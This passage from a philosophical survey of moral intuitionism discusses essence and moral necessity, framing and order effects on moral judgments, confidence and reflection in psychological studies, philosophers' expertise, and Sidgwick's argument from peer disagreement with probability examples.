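### What belongs to a kind of act

Some recent intuitionists think that people can also grasp why a moral principle has to be true. Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau argue in *The Moral Universe* (2024) that the moral status of certain kinds of act is part of what those acts are. They call the method of discovering this "Pricean reflection". In an example that Bedke quotes, a person reflects on what it is to protect one's children from lethal danger and sees that an act could not be of this kind unless there were a strong moral reason to do it.

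The essence of an act is what it is at its core. This is a stronger notion than necessity, because whatever belongs to a thing's essence is necessarily true of it, but not everything necessarily true of a thing belongs to its essence. *The Source of Normativity* (Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau 2023) uses an example from Aristotle, who observed that human beings may be necessarily featherless although being featherless is not part of what a human being is. The essence can also explain the necessity. If someone asks why 3 is a number, the best answer may be that this is what it is to be 3, and there may be nothing more to explain.

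Ross had argued similarly. When he imagined two men dying alone together, he suspected that anyone who thought the promise between them no longer mattered had not "reflected on what a promise is". This reasonably explains how someone might come to know his principle. But it does not settle his dispute with Moore because, as Bedke points out, really grasping a truth and merely seeming to grasp it may feel the same on views of this kind. The method also does not favour Ross's side from the start. To illustrate how essences could explain fundamental principles, Bengson and colleagues use the principle that an act is required because it maximises well-being. They doubt this principle, but a utilitarian could claim to have found it by reflecting on what it is for an act to be required.

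### Could moral principles have been different?

Some philosophers deny that moral principles are necessary in the strictest sense. In *The Varieties of Necessity* (2002), Kit Fine distinguished three kinds of necessity. Some claims could not have been false in any circumstances, because of the nature of the things they describe. Others are necessary only because of the laws of nature, such as the claim that a house will fall if its foundations are dug away. Fine thought that moral principles have a third kind of necessity, which does not reduce to either of the others. On this view, nothing in the nature of pain or wrongness guarantees that causing pain is wrong. So in the strictest sense, two acts could be alike in every nonmoral way and still differ morally.

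If Fine is right, Bealer's requirement is too strong for ethics. Someone thinking clearly about Ross's principle might decide that it could, in the strictest sense, have been false, and their conviction would then not count as a rational intuition. Bengson and colleagues would answer that the principle follows from what a promise is. Ordinary moral convictions cannot easily settle this, because ordinary people do not distinguish the two kinds of necessity.

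But an intuitionist may not need to settle this question. Gideon Rosen, who defends a view like Fine's, suggests, roughly, that a claim is morally necessary if it would have been true however the non-moral facts had turned out. People can apply this test without deciding what is possible in the strictest sense. The claim about smoking fails because it would be false if tobacco were harmless, but the principle about promises seems to pass. The weaker requirement separates moral principles from beliefs that depend on ordinary facts about as well as Bealer's.

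### Must people have a view about necessity?

A child who is furious that her friend broke a promise probably has no opinion about whether promises matter in every possible world. It would be strange to conclude that she therefore has no moral intuition. Pust's version allows that she has one if the principle would seem necessary to her once she considered the question. But nobody knows what she would say, and by the time she can understand the question, many of her other views may have changed.

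Huemer avoids the problem by leaving necessity out of his definition, so the child's conviction can count as an intuition. He can still distinguish her conviction from the expectation that the house will fall, as long as that expectation depends on memories of other things falling. But his definition makes it harder to tell a claim that seems true only because of a forgotten fact from one that seems true by itself. Asking whether the claim had to be true helps to distinguish them, even if necessity is not part of the definition of an intuition.

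### Customs that seem unalterable

A guest who imagines the rules of etiquette changing can tell that she follows them only because they are the custom. But some customs are so familiar that people cannot imagine doing without them. Someone who grew up in a strict caste system may find it inconceivable that a priest's son could marry a sweeper's daughter without doing wrong. If he asks himself whether such a marriage has to be wrong, he will answer yes, because his failure to imagine an alternative will feel to him like seeing that there isn't one.

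The same thing can happen outside ethics, as with the truth schema that Bealer rejects. Ross compared moral principles to the axioms of geometry, which he thought expressed the structure of space. For centuries, educated people thought that space had to obey Euclid's axioms, and Kant based a theory of knowledge partly on this. But Einstein's general theory of relativity, published fifteen years before Ross's book, implies that space near a massive body such as the sun does not obey Euclid's axioms.

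Mathematicians discovered non-Euclidean geometry by working out in detail what would follow if one of Euclid's axioms were false. Someone who doubts a moral rule can similarly describe a society without it and ask what exactly would be wrong there. For the man raised in the caste system, this is a better test than asking whether the marriage has to be wrong, but he is unlikely to try it while he feels sure of the answer.

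## Does being sure of a moral judgment count in its favour?

Several intuitionists hold that a moral judgment counts as evidence only if the person making it is sure of it. But a man who cannot imagine a priest's son rightly marrying a sweeper's daughter will probably be very sure that such a marriage is wrong. Whether the intuitionists are right depends partly on what "being sure" means.

Confidence is how certain a person feels when making a judgment. Firmness is how much it takes to make them give it up. Stability is whether they would give the same answer next week or to a reworded question. These often go together, but not always. A juror may feel certain that a sentence is too harsh, then change her mind as soon as another juror disagrees. A man may cling for years to a doubtful belief about his brother's divorce because giving it up would mean apologising. Someone else may always give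 the same answer about whether it is wrong not to tip, but only lean slightly towards it.

Audi requires intuitions to be firmly held, and Rawls required moral judgments to be made with confidence. Rawls also required stability, meaning that different judges reach the same judgment, so it would not be enough for one person to keep giving the same answer.

Huemer calls an intuition strong when the claim clearly seems true, which is different from being confident that it is true. For example, Stratton-Lake accepts the proof that 0.999…, with the nines repeating forever, equals 1, but it still seems to him that they are not equal.

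### Why Huemer does not rank intuitions by strength alone

In *Moral Knowledge*, Huemer gives a stronger intuition more weight, other things being equal. He also gives more weight to intuitions that are widely shared, simple in content and less open to bias. His verdict that a bystander should turn the trolley onto an empty track has all these features, so we can't tell from it how much strength counts by itself.

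Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, argues that the strength of an intuition is not enough to show that it is reliable. A court would not let a defendant's friends or enemies sit on the jury, and it would excuse a rape victim from the jury in a rape trial, because strong feelings can distort people's judgment even when they have nothing to gain. Huemer thinks strong feelings can distort intuitions too. He compares the claim that it is acceptable to kill deformed infants with the principle that a being has a right to something only if it can desire that thing. The claim about infants has far more emotional impact. But if newborn babies cannot desire to go on living, the principle implies that they have no right to life. Someone who ranked intuitions by strength alone would reject the principle at once, without asking how much of their horror came from a bias towards babies. Their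 horror may also be a response to a real wrong, but its strength does not show that it is.

Sidgwick had similarly warned that a strong sentiment can pass for an intuition. But abstract claims can also seem truer than they are, because people tend to test them only against typical cases. For example, it seems obvious that if one event caused another, the second would not have happened without the first. Most people lose this intuition when they hear Huemer's case of two gunmen who fire at the same man. The first bullet to arrive kills him, but if that gunman had not fired, the other bullet would have.

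Huemer therefore advises people to look for a large body of intuitions that fit together, and not to put great weight on any single one.

### Do verdicts change with the wording?

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave people dilemmas in which somebody had to die. They described the same outcomes to half the participants in terms of killing and to the other half in terms of saving. The wording strongly influenced people's answers. In the switch case, people were more likely to agree to divert the trolley if the question was about saving the five than if it was about killing the one. In a second study, changing the order of the dilemmas affected answers in a series made up of a single kind of dilemma, but had no major effect in two other series.

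The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong uses findings like these against intuitionism. The wording of a question and the story before it make no difference to whether an act is right. So if they change people's verdicts, he argues, those verdicts are unreliable, and nobody is justified in holding them without support from other beliefs. McDonald et al. (2021) explain that the argument is a problem for intuitionists who think moral judgments are justified when a reliable process produces them.

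Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replies that Sinnott-Armstrong never estimated how often wording or order decides a verdict. She proposes a method and applies it to a 1996 experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, in which participants read about a man who sells his car and lies to the buyer about a likely defect. Some participants read a version in which the buyer was a stranger, then an acquaintance, then a friend. Others read the versions in the opposite order. Of those who began with the stranger, 88% judged the lie worse when the man told it to a friend, compared with 66% of those who began with the friend. From this difference, Demaree-Cotton estimates that 22% of people would have answered differently in the other order. Across the thirty significant effects she collected, an average of 80% would have given the same answer. She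 tentatively considers this reliable enough for an intuition to have some initial justification.

Her figure measures stability rather than reliability, since the 80% who would keep their answer could all be mistaken. The true rate of switching may also be higher than 20%, because people who switch in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. But someone who switches between "yes" and "no" must be right in one of the two orders. If 20% of people switch and each order is equally common, switching accounts for an error rate of only 10%.

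People's verdicts on some trolley cases are more stable than on others. In one experiment in Demaree-Cotton's collection, 94% of people found it acceptable to turn the trolley if they read the switch case first, but only 78% did if they read the footbridge case first. The order made almost no difference to the footbridge case, where 46% found it acceptable to push the man in one order and 48% in the other. Demaree-Cotton suspects that verdicts on everyday moral questions are more stable still, because other research has found that framing affects strongly held attitudes less, but she admits that nobody has confirmed this for moral judgments.

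Intuitionists can point out that a shift in approval need not reverse a verdict. An act's average rating may fall only because some people who strongly approved now approve mildly, and they have not contradicted themselves. Even in the switch case above, most people approved in both orders. But in a smaller experiment, the order did reverse the majority verdict. Among people who read the most acceptable cases first, 32% said that the man at the switch should not turn the trolley, compared with 68% among those who read the least acceptable cases first. Each group had only 25 people, so the gap amounts to nine people.

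Intuitionists can also question whether the answers express moral intuitions at all. Demaree-Cotton leaves out the study by Petrinovich and O'Neill because it asked people to choose what to do, and people may not choose what they judge to be right. A bystander might think it permissible to turn the trolley but be unable to bring themselves to do it. Answers also vary with the wording of the question. *Wording effects in moral judgments* reports that people were more willing to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". Their judgments may still be stable, because someone who acts wrongly through an honest mistake may not deserve blame. Finally, participants have to answer even if no verdict seems true to them, and the previous story may then easily influence their answer.

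Ross could add that he never claimed to know verdicts on cases, only which considerations count. In *Intuitions about moral relevance*, Dabbagh discusses an experiment in which framing did not affect people's intuitions about which features of a case are morally relevant. But such intuitions are not always stable. In one of Haidt and Baron's comparisons, 80% of people judged a harmful act worse than a harmful omission when they read about the omission first, compared with 50% when they read about the act first.

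### What does confidence predict?

Averages don't show whether a particular person's verdict would change. *On intuitional stability* (Wright, 2010) reports two studies suggesting that intuitions about particular cases are often stable, and that people can tell by introspection which ones are. Many of the cases were about knowledge rather than ethics. In one, a man always guesses the temperature correctly without knowing why, and participants had to say whether he knows the temperature. In the first study, 55% said he did after reading about someone who clearly lacked knowledge, but only 40% did after reading about someone who clearly had it. Later experiments with much larger groups mostly failed to reproduce this order effect.

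The Israeli psychologist Asher Koriat offers an explanation of why confidence might predict stability. Koriat and Adiv (2012), in *Confidence in one's social beliefs*, gave 41 students 60 statements, such as "Old people are a heavy burden on society". The students marked each statement true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They did this six times over two days. They repeated 96.9% of the answers they had been more confident of in the first round, and 85.5% of the others. Their confidence averaged 78.9 when they agreed with the majority and 68.7 when they disagreed. They answered alone, so they were probably not responding to social pressure.

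On Koriat's model, a person judging a statement thinks of a few considerations, each favouring either "true" or "false". They go with the majority, and feel more confident the more the considerations agree. People with similar experiences draw on much the same stock of considerations. Suppose 70% of the stock favours "true" and a person thinks of seven considerations. The chance that at least six favour "true" is about 33%, while the chance that at least six favour "false" is about 0.4%. So someone who reaches the less common answer will usually have thought of considerations on both sides and will feel less sure. They are also more likely to change their answer next time.

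If the model is right, confidence shows which answer the shared stock favours, and that answer may be false. Nagel (2011), in *Intuitions and Experiments*, describes an earlier experiment by Koriat in which people matched pairs of opposites in languages they did not know with their translations, for example by guessing which of two Hindi words meant "sad" and which meant "happy". Among the pairs that most people matched correctly, 79.6% of the more confident guesses were right, compared with 69.6% of the less confident ones. Among the pairs that most people got wrong, the more confident guesses were less often right, at 24.2% compared with 34.5%.

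*Subjective Confidence as a Monitor of the Replicability of the Response* reports ten studies in which confidence predicted whether a person would repeat an answer and whether others would give it too, even when the question had no true answer. Finding the same pattern in ethics would therefore not be evidence that there are moral truths or that people know them.

Things unrelated to the truth can also make people more confident. Koriat and Adiv cite evidence that people find a statement more believable after hearing it repeatedly, and are surer of their answers when the question is in an easy-to-read font. Repetition may explain why the familiar opinions that Sidgwick warned about can seem self-evident.

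### Firm convictions and missing reasons

*The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) reviews research on attitudes that people see as matters of basic right and wrong. People take these convictions to be universally and objectively true, and authorities and peers have comparatively little influence on them. Luttrell and Togans (2021) report that people resist persuasion more when they see an attitude as moral, even after researchers control for how certain they are, so certainty alone does not explain the resistance.

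Resisting persuasion is admirable in someone who refuses to join a lynch mob, but not in a slave-owner who refuses to listen to abolitionists. Audi's condition is stricter in one respect than mere resistance to persuasion, since he expects people to give up an intuition when they have weighty reasons against it. A psychologist who measures only how rarely people change their minds cannot tell this kind of firmness from stubbornness.

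Some people in Haidt's study went on condemning the brother and sister after their reasons had failed. The psychologist Edward Royzman and his colleagues replied in 2015 that many people do not believe the story's assurance that the sex did no harm. If so, these people were inferring that the sex was wrong because it was harmful, which meant rejecting part of the story. Their firmness would then be little evidence of whether harmless incest is wrong.

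### When is confidence a sign of truth?

Nagel does not conclude from Koriat's work that people should ignore their confidence. In visual judgments, people are usually more accurate when they are more confident, because eyesight is generally reliable and illusions are rare. She thinks people are also reliable at telling what others know, partly because they use this ability to predict what others will say and do, and can learn from their mistakes.

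Moral judgments rarely get this sort of correction. If a slave-owner predicts that his slaves will be content and they run away, he learns that he was wrong about their feelings, but he can go on believing that owning them is permissible. So a person needs some other reason to think that the considerations that come to mind mostly point towards the truth. It would help to know that people with very different upbringings are confident of the same judgment, or that the judgment has survived a serious search for counterexamples.

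Doubt may be more useful than confidence. If Koriat is right, people who feel unsure of a verdict are more likely to change it next time, which is a good reason not to rely on that verdict yet. The man raised in the caste system has no such warning, because almost everything that comes to his mind supports the rule.

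## Does reflection separate intuitions from hasty reactions?

Intuitionists seem to disagree about whether a verdict reached after reflection is still an intuition. Sidgwick accepted a claim as self-evident only if it still seemed so after careful reflection. In *Moral Knowledge*, Huemer defines an intuition as an initial appearance, the way things seem to people before reasoning. If reflection is a kind of reasoning, then how a claim seems after Sidgwick's test is not an intuition in Huemer's sense.

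The conflict disappears once we distinguish two meanings of "reflection." Suppose a woman promised a dying friend that she would plant an oak on his land, and now wonders whether she may forget about it. She might ask herself exactly what she promised, and whether she is only afraid of what his family will think. When she sets that fear aside and considers the promise again, breaking it seems wrong to her. This kind of reflection helps her see the claim clearly. Or she might reason that breaking the promise would hurt his family, and that it is wrong to hurt them. This second kind derives the claim from premises. If she learns that the family would rather not have the tree, she loses the support that her argument gave the claim, but not the support from the first kind of reflection.

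Huemer's definition rules out inference from other beliefs but doesn't limit how long a person may think about a claim. A verdict she reaches after an hour can therefore be an initial appearance. An immediate verdict may not be one, because she may have inferred it without noticing.

In practice people mix intuition and reasoning. One of Huemer's examples of an intuitive claim is that if a person has a right to do something, nobody has a right to forcibly prevent them from doing it. This sounds obvious until one thinks of a boxing match, where each boxer has a right to throw a punch and the other has a right to block it. A reader who infers from this that the claim needs a qualification has used reasoning, but only to rule out the unqualified version. The qualified version can then seem true without being inferred from anything.

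### Is reflection a hidden inference?

Audi similarly distinguishes two sorts of conclusion. People draw a conclusion of inference from premises they treat as evidence, whereas a conclusion of reflection emerges from thinking about something as a whole. For example, a member of a hiring panel may notice that a reference never mentions the candidate's teaching and infer that the writer has doubts about it. Or she may read the letter twice and sense that the praise is forced, without relying on any particular sentence. Audi argues in *Intuition, inference, and rational disagreement in ethics* that a moral judgment about a single case can be justified without inference, even though intuitionists do not consider such judgments self-evident.

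Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who also argues against intuitionism from framing effects, doubts that the distinction holds. In *Reflections on Reflection in Robert Audi's Moral Intuitionism*, he asks whether Audi's kind of reflection involves inference. The panel member's impression must come from something in the letter. If it comes from the stiff adjectives and the lack of anecdotes, she seems to have used these as premises without listing them.

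Audi's answer in *Moral Perception Defended* (2015) also applies here. He describes families queuing for food, where one family gets a larger box than the others despite having fewer members. An onlooker has an immediate sense of injustice. It depends on what she sees, but Audi calls it a direct response, not based on any premise. "Direct" describes how the judgment is justified and doesn't restrict what may happen in her brain.

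May (2019), in *Précis of Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind*, draws on a large body of research to argue that intuitive moral judgments are driven by automatic, unconscious inferences about such things as how much harm someone caused and whether they intended it. He compares these to the inferences viewers make at the start of a film, when they see a couple looking unhappy in separate rooms and gather that the two have just had a fight, without consciously going through the steps.

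Audi can accept all this, but then the onlooker cannot show that her judgment is a conclusion of reflection by noticing that she took no inferential steps. The test is whether the judgment needs support from other beliefs, and she could be wrong about that. A physicist who sees a vapour trail needs a theory to connect it with a proton. It is less clear what the onlooker needs to connect the boxes with injustice, apart from the moral claim that equal need calls for equal treatment.

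That claim limits the force of Sinnott-Armstrong's question. Most intuitionists hold that nobody can reasonably infer a moral conclusion from wholly non-moral premises. If they are right, a hidden inference about the boxes must use a moral premise, and people cannot have inferred all such premises from earlier ones. In that case, people may well infer their verdicts on particular cases, but they do not infer all of the more general claims behind them. This would do little harm to Ross's view, since he never claimed to know the verdicts.

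Sinnott-Armstrong also asks whether a conclusion reached by reflection can be justified unless the person believes that their reflection is reliable. If it can't, the belief would seem to rest on an inference of the form "my reflection is reliable, and this is its result". Bedke reports that Nathan Ballantyne and Joshua Thurow answered a related argument of Sinnott-Armstrong's by pointing out that removing a reason for doubt can restore the support a belief had before. Once the woman with the oak tree satisfies herself that she isn't just afraid of the family, her verdict can again rest on how the promise seems to her. This works for a particular doubt that she can check. It would help less if there were evidence that reflection generally fails to correct people's mistakes, and psychologists have looked for such evidence.

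### Does slower thinking change people's verdicts?

According to the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, fast emotional responses tend to make people reject harmful acts, even when those acts would save more lives. Slower, controlled thinking tends to make people approve of the acts in those cases, which Greene calls a utilitarian judgment. If Greene is right, refusing to push the man off the footbridge looks like the hasty reaction, and people who thought for longer would tend to change their minds.

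Greene, Morelli and colleagues (2008), in *Cognitive Load Selectively Interferes with Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, tested the role of controlled thinking. Participants read dilemmas such as one in which enemy soldiers will find and kill a hidden group of people unless a parent smothers a crying baby. In some trials they also had to watch a stream of digits and press a key whenever a 5 appeared. The extra task slowed participants when they approved of the harmful act but did not affect their speed when they rejected it.

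The theory also predicted that the digits would make people approve less often, but they did not. Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* calls this puzzling and suggests that the digits may have interfered for a simpler reason. Someone who approves of smothering the baby is usually relying on a comparison of numbers, and the stream of digits might make them stop and check it. Even without the digits, utilitarian judgments were slower only among the participants who seldom made them.

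Later results conflict. In the largest experiments that bear directly on the question, reported in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, the researchers made 543 people answer quickly and 559 others wait before answering. The hurried group gave utilitarian answers to 48.6% of the dilemmas and the other group to 45.3%. The difference was not statistically significant, and it went in the opposite direction from the one Greene's theory predicts. In another experiment, 143 people answered under mental load and 168 without it, again with no significant difference. In *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* (2025), 102 people answered while holding patterns of dots in memory. Those with harder patterns gave more utilitarian answers when the dilemma was about whether to act, but there was no difference when it was about whether to refrain.

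Bence Bago and Wim De Neys (2019) asked people for two answers to each dilemma, the first that came to mind and another after they had thought about it. According to Quinlan and Cohen's summary in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025), both answers were utilitarian in about 74% of the pairs. In 10%, both were deontological, meaning that the person rejected the harmful act both times. Only about 11% went from a deontological answer to a utilitarian one, the change Greene's theory predicts. So 87% of the final utilitarian answers had been utilitarian from the start.

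These dilemmas were presumably easier than the footbridge case, where fewer people approve of the harmful act. Still, the results suggest that people can consider the number of lives at stake very quickly. Those who refuse to sacrifice someone seem to notice the numbers too. *Dual processes and moral conflict* reports three studies in which people who gave deontological answers were sensitive to the conflict between the two options, and mental load did not reduce this sensitivity.

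Quinlan and Cohen conclude that the evidence for Greene's theory is weak. They favour a rival single-process theory, so they are not neutral, but one of their criticisms doesn't depend on that theory. Researchers usually call an answer "utilitarian" if it saves more people. Someone who answers at random, or misreads the story, will often give that answer without any utilitarian thinking. In a study by other researchers, five professional philosophers judged that fewer than half of the dilemmas in a set based on Greene's involved a choice between a utilitarian and a deontological option.

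Even if Greene had been entirely right, intuitionists would have a further reason not to worry. A person who thinks slowly, compares five deaths with one and approves of pushing the man has inferred a conclusion from the numbers and a principle about them. That is reasoning in the second sense, and it may be good reasoning. But it doesn't show what the same person would think if they instead spent the time considering what it is to push a stranger to his death, and whether doing so seems wrong for that reason or only because it is unpleasant to imagine.

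### Is time a measure of reflection?

Most of these experiments changed how much time or attention people had, but not how they used it. Someone can spend two minutes on a dilemma thinking about something else. According to *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?* (2026), decision time does not correspond one-to-one with reliance on intuition or deliberation. In its study of generous choices, the link between response time and generosity depended on how readily a person takes other people's perspectives. Scores on a standard test of analytic reflection did not show the same pattern. Response time and reflection tests, the two measures of careful thought that psychologists use most often, may therefore measure different things.

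Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports that when people thought about the reasons for their choices, they became more sensitive to moral norms, such as rules against causing harm, but not more sensitive to consequences. This differs from what Greene's theory suggests.

Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Greene (2012) came closer to testing whether people think well when they think for longer. In one experiment, some participants first took a short test of questions whose obvious answers are wrong, meant to make them more reflective. Those who did better on it then made more utilitarian judgments. Other researchers have struggled to reproduce effects of this kind. In a second experiment, participants read a story like Haidt's about consenting adult siblings who have sex, and then either a strong or a weak argument that the siblings had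 done nothing wrong. The strong argument was more persuasive, but only among participants who had extra time to think.

If that result is right, people used the time to assess the argument. But the argument was someone else's, so even this experiment is mostly about reflection in the second sense. It is also about how people revise a judgment. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) points to the same gap in Greene's theory, which is mainly about how people reach their first verdict, not how they respond to a counterargument.

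### Does expertise protect philosophers?

Philosophers sometimes dismiss surveys of ordinary people because they think trained philosophers reflect better. Trained philosophers know the standard cases, understand the distinctions, and have practice in ignoring irrelevant details. One can reasonably expect this to help, as training helps chess players and radiologists.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) found that changing the order of moral cases affected professional philosophers' verdicts about as much as those of two other groups. Some of the cases concerned whether it matters if a death is a means to saving others or only a side effect. The order also affected whether the philosophers afterwards accepted some general moral principles related to the cases. This weakens the defence that intuitionists can rely on principles when verdicts about cases are unstable, though the principles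 were controversial, unlike Ross's claim that making a promise gives us some moral reason to keep it.

In a 2015 paper they tested reflection itself. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to use the time to consider different versions and descriptions of the case. This is close to what an intuitionist would recommend, but it did not reduce the effects of order or wording among philosophers or other academics. The effects were also no smaller among people who said they already had a stable opinion or were experts on the issue in question.

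Other experiments had similar results, with some exceptions. Markus Kneer and colleagues (2021) ran five studies with more than 1,800 people and found that participants prompted to reflect carefully gave the same answers to philosophical thought experiments as those who weren't. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann (2022) tested ethicists and laypeople for five well-known biases. Some of the biases also affected the ethicists, who had a slight advantage in certain cases. Two later studies, one of them by Horvath and Wiegmann, did not replicate an earlier finding that philosophers judge an act differently when they imagine doing it themselves.

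So expertise seems to be a weak safeguard against this sort of error. This may be because moral judgments are rarely corrected, whereas a chess player who misjudges a position soon loses. Training may still help with other things, such as noticing that a claim is ambiguous or that two principles conflict, but none of these experiments was designed to measure that.

### Judgments and seemings

Bedke replies that the experiments record people's judgments, which need not match their intuitions. If the order of the cases changed what a utilitarian said about the surgeon, it may have changed how much weight she gave her theory, while the case still seemed the same to her. This applies especially to philosophers, who are more likely to have a theory.

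This criticism of the method is fair, but it gives intuitionists no evidence that seemings are stable. Intuitions are also less useful if they are stable but don't steady the judgments of people who reflect on them professionally. Intuitionists need a study that could show that reflection works.

Before and after reflecting, the participants would have to report separately what seems true to them and what they believe, with "neither seems true" as a possible answer. The researchers would check that they understood the story and accepted what it stipulates, because a person who doesn't believe that the siblings did no harm is judging a different case. One group would then reflect in the first sense, for example by restating the claim in their own words, changing one detail at a time, and asking whether fear, disgust or habit would explain their answer. Another group would spend the same time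 listing arguments, and a third would do something unrelated.

The researchers would then test whether the order and wording of the cases influenced the first group less than the others. Agreement alone would not be enough, since people who reflect in the same culture may come to share a mistake. Schwitzgebel and Cushman used part of this design when they made participants wait before answering. The delay didn't reduce the influence of order and wording, which is evidence that a few minutes' attention has little effect. It is weaker evidence about the kind of reflection Sidgwick had in mind, which took him years and involved conversation with other people.

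### Can slow thought make things worse?

On Haidt's model, people usually reach a verdict first and then reason to defend it. Someone who recoils from an act and then thinks about it for an hour may end up with the same reaction and some arguments for it. This is a danger for reflection in both senses. A slave-owner who asks himself whether his slaves are really fit to be owned will probably think of times when they seemed childish or idle, and it will seem clearer to him than before that they are fit to be owned.

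Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results look like a case of this among philosophers. A philosopher whose verdict was caused by the order of the stories may then accept whichever principle fits it, and would sincerely cite that principle as her reason if asked. Bago and De Neys's participants kept their first answer about 84% of the time. They may have checked it and found it sound, or merely thought of something to say for it, and we can't tell which from the percentages.

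Thinking slowly does not always have this effect. But people do not always use the time only to defend their first reaction, since the quality of the argument made a difference to Paxton's participants when they had time to think. The effect seems to depend on whether people have something to consider that counts against their verdict. A person reflecting alone can try to find a case where the claim fails, or ask whether she would have found the same reason convincing if it had supported the opposite answer. This is usually easier with the help of someone who disagrees with her.

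## Does disagreement among thoughtful people defeat an intuition?

When two people disagree, one may show the other a mistake. But sometimes they talk it through, find no mistake, and still disagree. Sidgwick thought that neither could then be certain, however evident their own view seemed.

### Sidgwick's argument for neutrality

Suppose Ruth thinks that a promise to someone who has since died is still binding, and Tom thinks that it isn't. The argument behind Sidgwick's fourth test applies to them as follows:

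1. Truth is the same for everybody.
2. Ruth affirms what Tom denies, so one of them is wrong.
3. Ruth has no more reason to suspect a mistake in Tom's mind than in her own.
4. So when she compares the two judgments, she should become neutral for the time being.
5. Someone who is neutral about a claim is not certain of it, so nobody can be certain of a claim while a disagreement like this continues.

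Sidgwick described the result as "an alternation and conflict", so Ruth will not feel undecided all the time. The promise will seem binding when she thinks about it, and she will be neutral again when she thinks about Tom.

The argument from disagreement also applies to beliefs people have inferred, so it is not only a problem for intuitionists. But intuitionists have fewer ways to settle a disagreement. If Ruth and Tom got different answers to a sum, they could compare their working, but there may be no working to compare when a claim just seems true to her and false to him.

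One objection is that thoughtful philosophers also disagree about Sidgwick's argument, so he should have been neutral about it too. This is awkward for him, but it does not show that the argument is wrong. A more useful question is when Ruth has no more reason to suspect Tom's judgment than her own. If she has some reason to trust herself more, she need not become neutral, although she may have to be less sure.

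### Who counts as a peer?

Our epistemic peers on a question are people who are as well informed, able and careful about it as we are. Cosker-Rowland (2017) observes that moral disagreement is especially troubling when the other person is roughly our peer and seems to know the relevant non-moral facts as well as we do.

Peers are easier to identify in other subjects. A patient can find out how often each of two doctors has made the right diagnosis. But to count how often Tom has been right about ethics, Ruth has to rely on her own moral judgments. She does better to look for the qualities of Rawls's competent judge, such as an open mind, which she can check without knowing what Tom thinks about promises to the dead.

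Some philosophers think their training makes them the experts. In *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*, Rini reports Kirk Ludwig's comparison with mathematicians, whose trained intuitions nobody distrusts just because untrained people have bad ones. But mathematicians can usually check an intuition by looking for a proof, and training did little to stop philosophers' judgments from changing with the order in which they saw the cases. Even if philosophers were the experts, they would still have to deal with disagreement among themselves.

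### Three against one

The number of people on each side also matters, but only if they reached their views independently. Suppose Ruth initially thinks the claim about promises to the dead is as likely to be true as false. She asks four people, each of whom is right about such questions 80% of the time. Three think the promise binds and one thinks it doesn't.

If they judged independently and the claim is true, the probability of these answers is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.1024. If the claim is false, it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.0064. The answers are 16 times as likely if the claim is true, so Ruth should be 16/17, or about 94%, confident that the majority is right.

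If only one of the three thought about the question and the other two copied her, Ruth has heard two independent judgments, one on each side. The probability of hearing them is 0.8 × 0.2 whether the claim is true or false, so the chance that the majority is right is 50%. If two of the three thought for themselves and the other copied, that chance is 80%.

People can copy each other's views without meaning to. Three friends who went to the same school or read the same newspaper may each feel that they reached their view alone. So a slave-owner should not be reassured when all his neighbours agree with him. The view of a single dissenter with a very different upbringing may count for more as evidence than the agreement of ten more neighbours. Sidgwick made a similar point about science. He thought that even experts accept most scientific generalisations largely because they believe that other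 experts "have seen for themselves the evidence".

Sidgwick's conclusion also depends heavily on Ruth and Tom being equally reliable. If each is right 80% of the time, their disagreement leaves a 50% probability that Ruth is right, which is Sidgwick's neutrality. If Ruth is right 90% of the time and Tom 80%, the probability that she is right is about 69%. She is no longer certain, but she can reasonably still think that the promise probably binds.

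Applying this method to a large survey without checking its assumptions would be a mistake. When judges are independent and equally reliable, only the difference in number between the two sides matters, so a split of 30 to 28 gives the same 94% as a split of 3 to 1. But independent judges who were right 80% of the time would almost never split 30 to 28. A split that close is evidence that they are less reliable than that or have influenced each other.

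### How much do people disagree?

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports a survey from late 2020 that was sent to 7,685 professional philosophers around the world and completed by 1,785. In the switch case, 63.4% thought one ought to turn the trolley and 13.3% thought one ought not to. In the footbridge case, 22.0% favoured pushing the man and 56.0% opposed it. The rest gave other answers. On normative theory, 32.1% accepted or leaned towards deontology, 30.6% consequentialism (the view that only consequences make acts right or wrong) and 37.0% virtue ethics, which bases ethics on good character. Some chose more than one.

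If each case has a right answer, these figures limit how reliable philosophers can be. Of those who took a side about the footbridge, 28% were for pushing, so at least 28% were wrong. In the switch case, at least 17% were wrong. Of the 1,152 philosophers who chose just one of the three theories, the largest group, the virtue ethicists, made up 38%. So if no two of the theories can both be true, at least 62% chose a false one. Philosophers therefore disagree much more about theories than about the switch, which gives some support to Ross's practice of testing theories against convictions. But most of them will have met the switch case as students, often with the same commentary, so they are not 1,785 independent judges.

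Philosophers also disagree widely about practical questions. 48.0% of the philosophers thought people may eat both meat and other animal products in ordinary circumstances, while 26.5% accepted vegetarianism and 18.4% veganism.

For *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues collected answers from 70,000 website visitors on the switch case, the footbridge case and Thomson's loop case, in which the one man's body stops the trolley on a side track. In every country, visitors approved of sacrificing the one man most often in the switch case (81% on average across countries), less often in the loop case (72%) and least often in the footbridge case (51%).

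The agreement on this order is impressive because people in 42 countries are unlikely to have copied one another. The researchers suggest that basic mental processes, rather than cultural norms, explain it. But people who share a way of thinking may also share its mistakes, so their judgments may not be fully independent.

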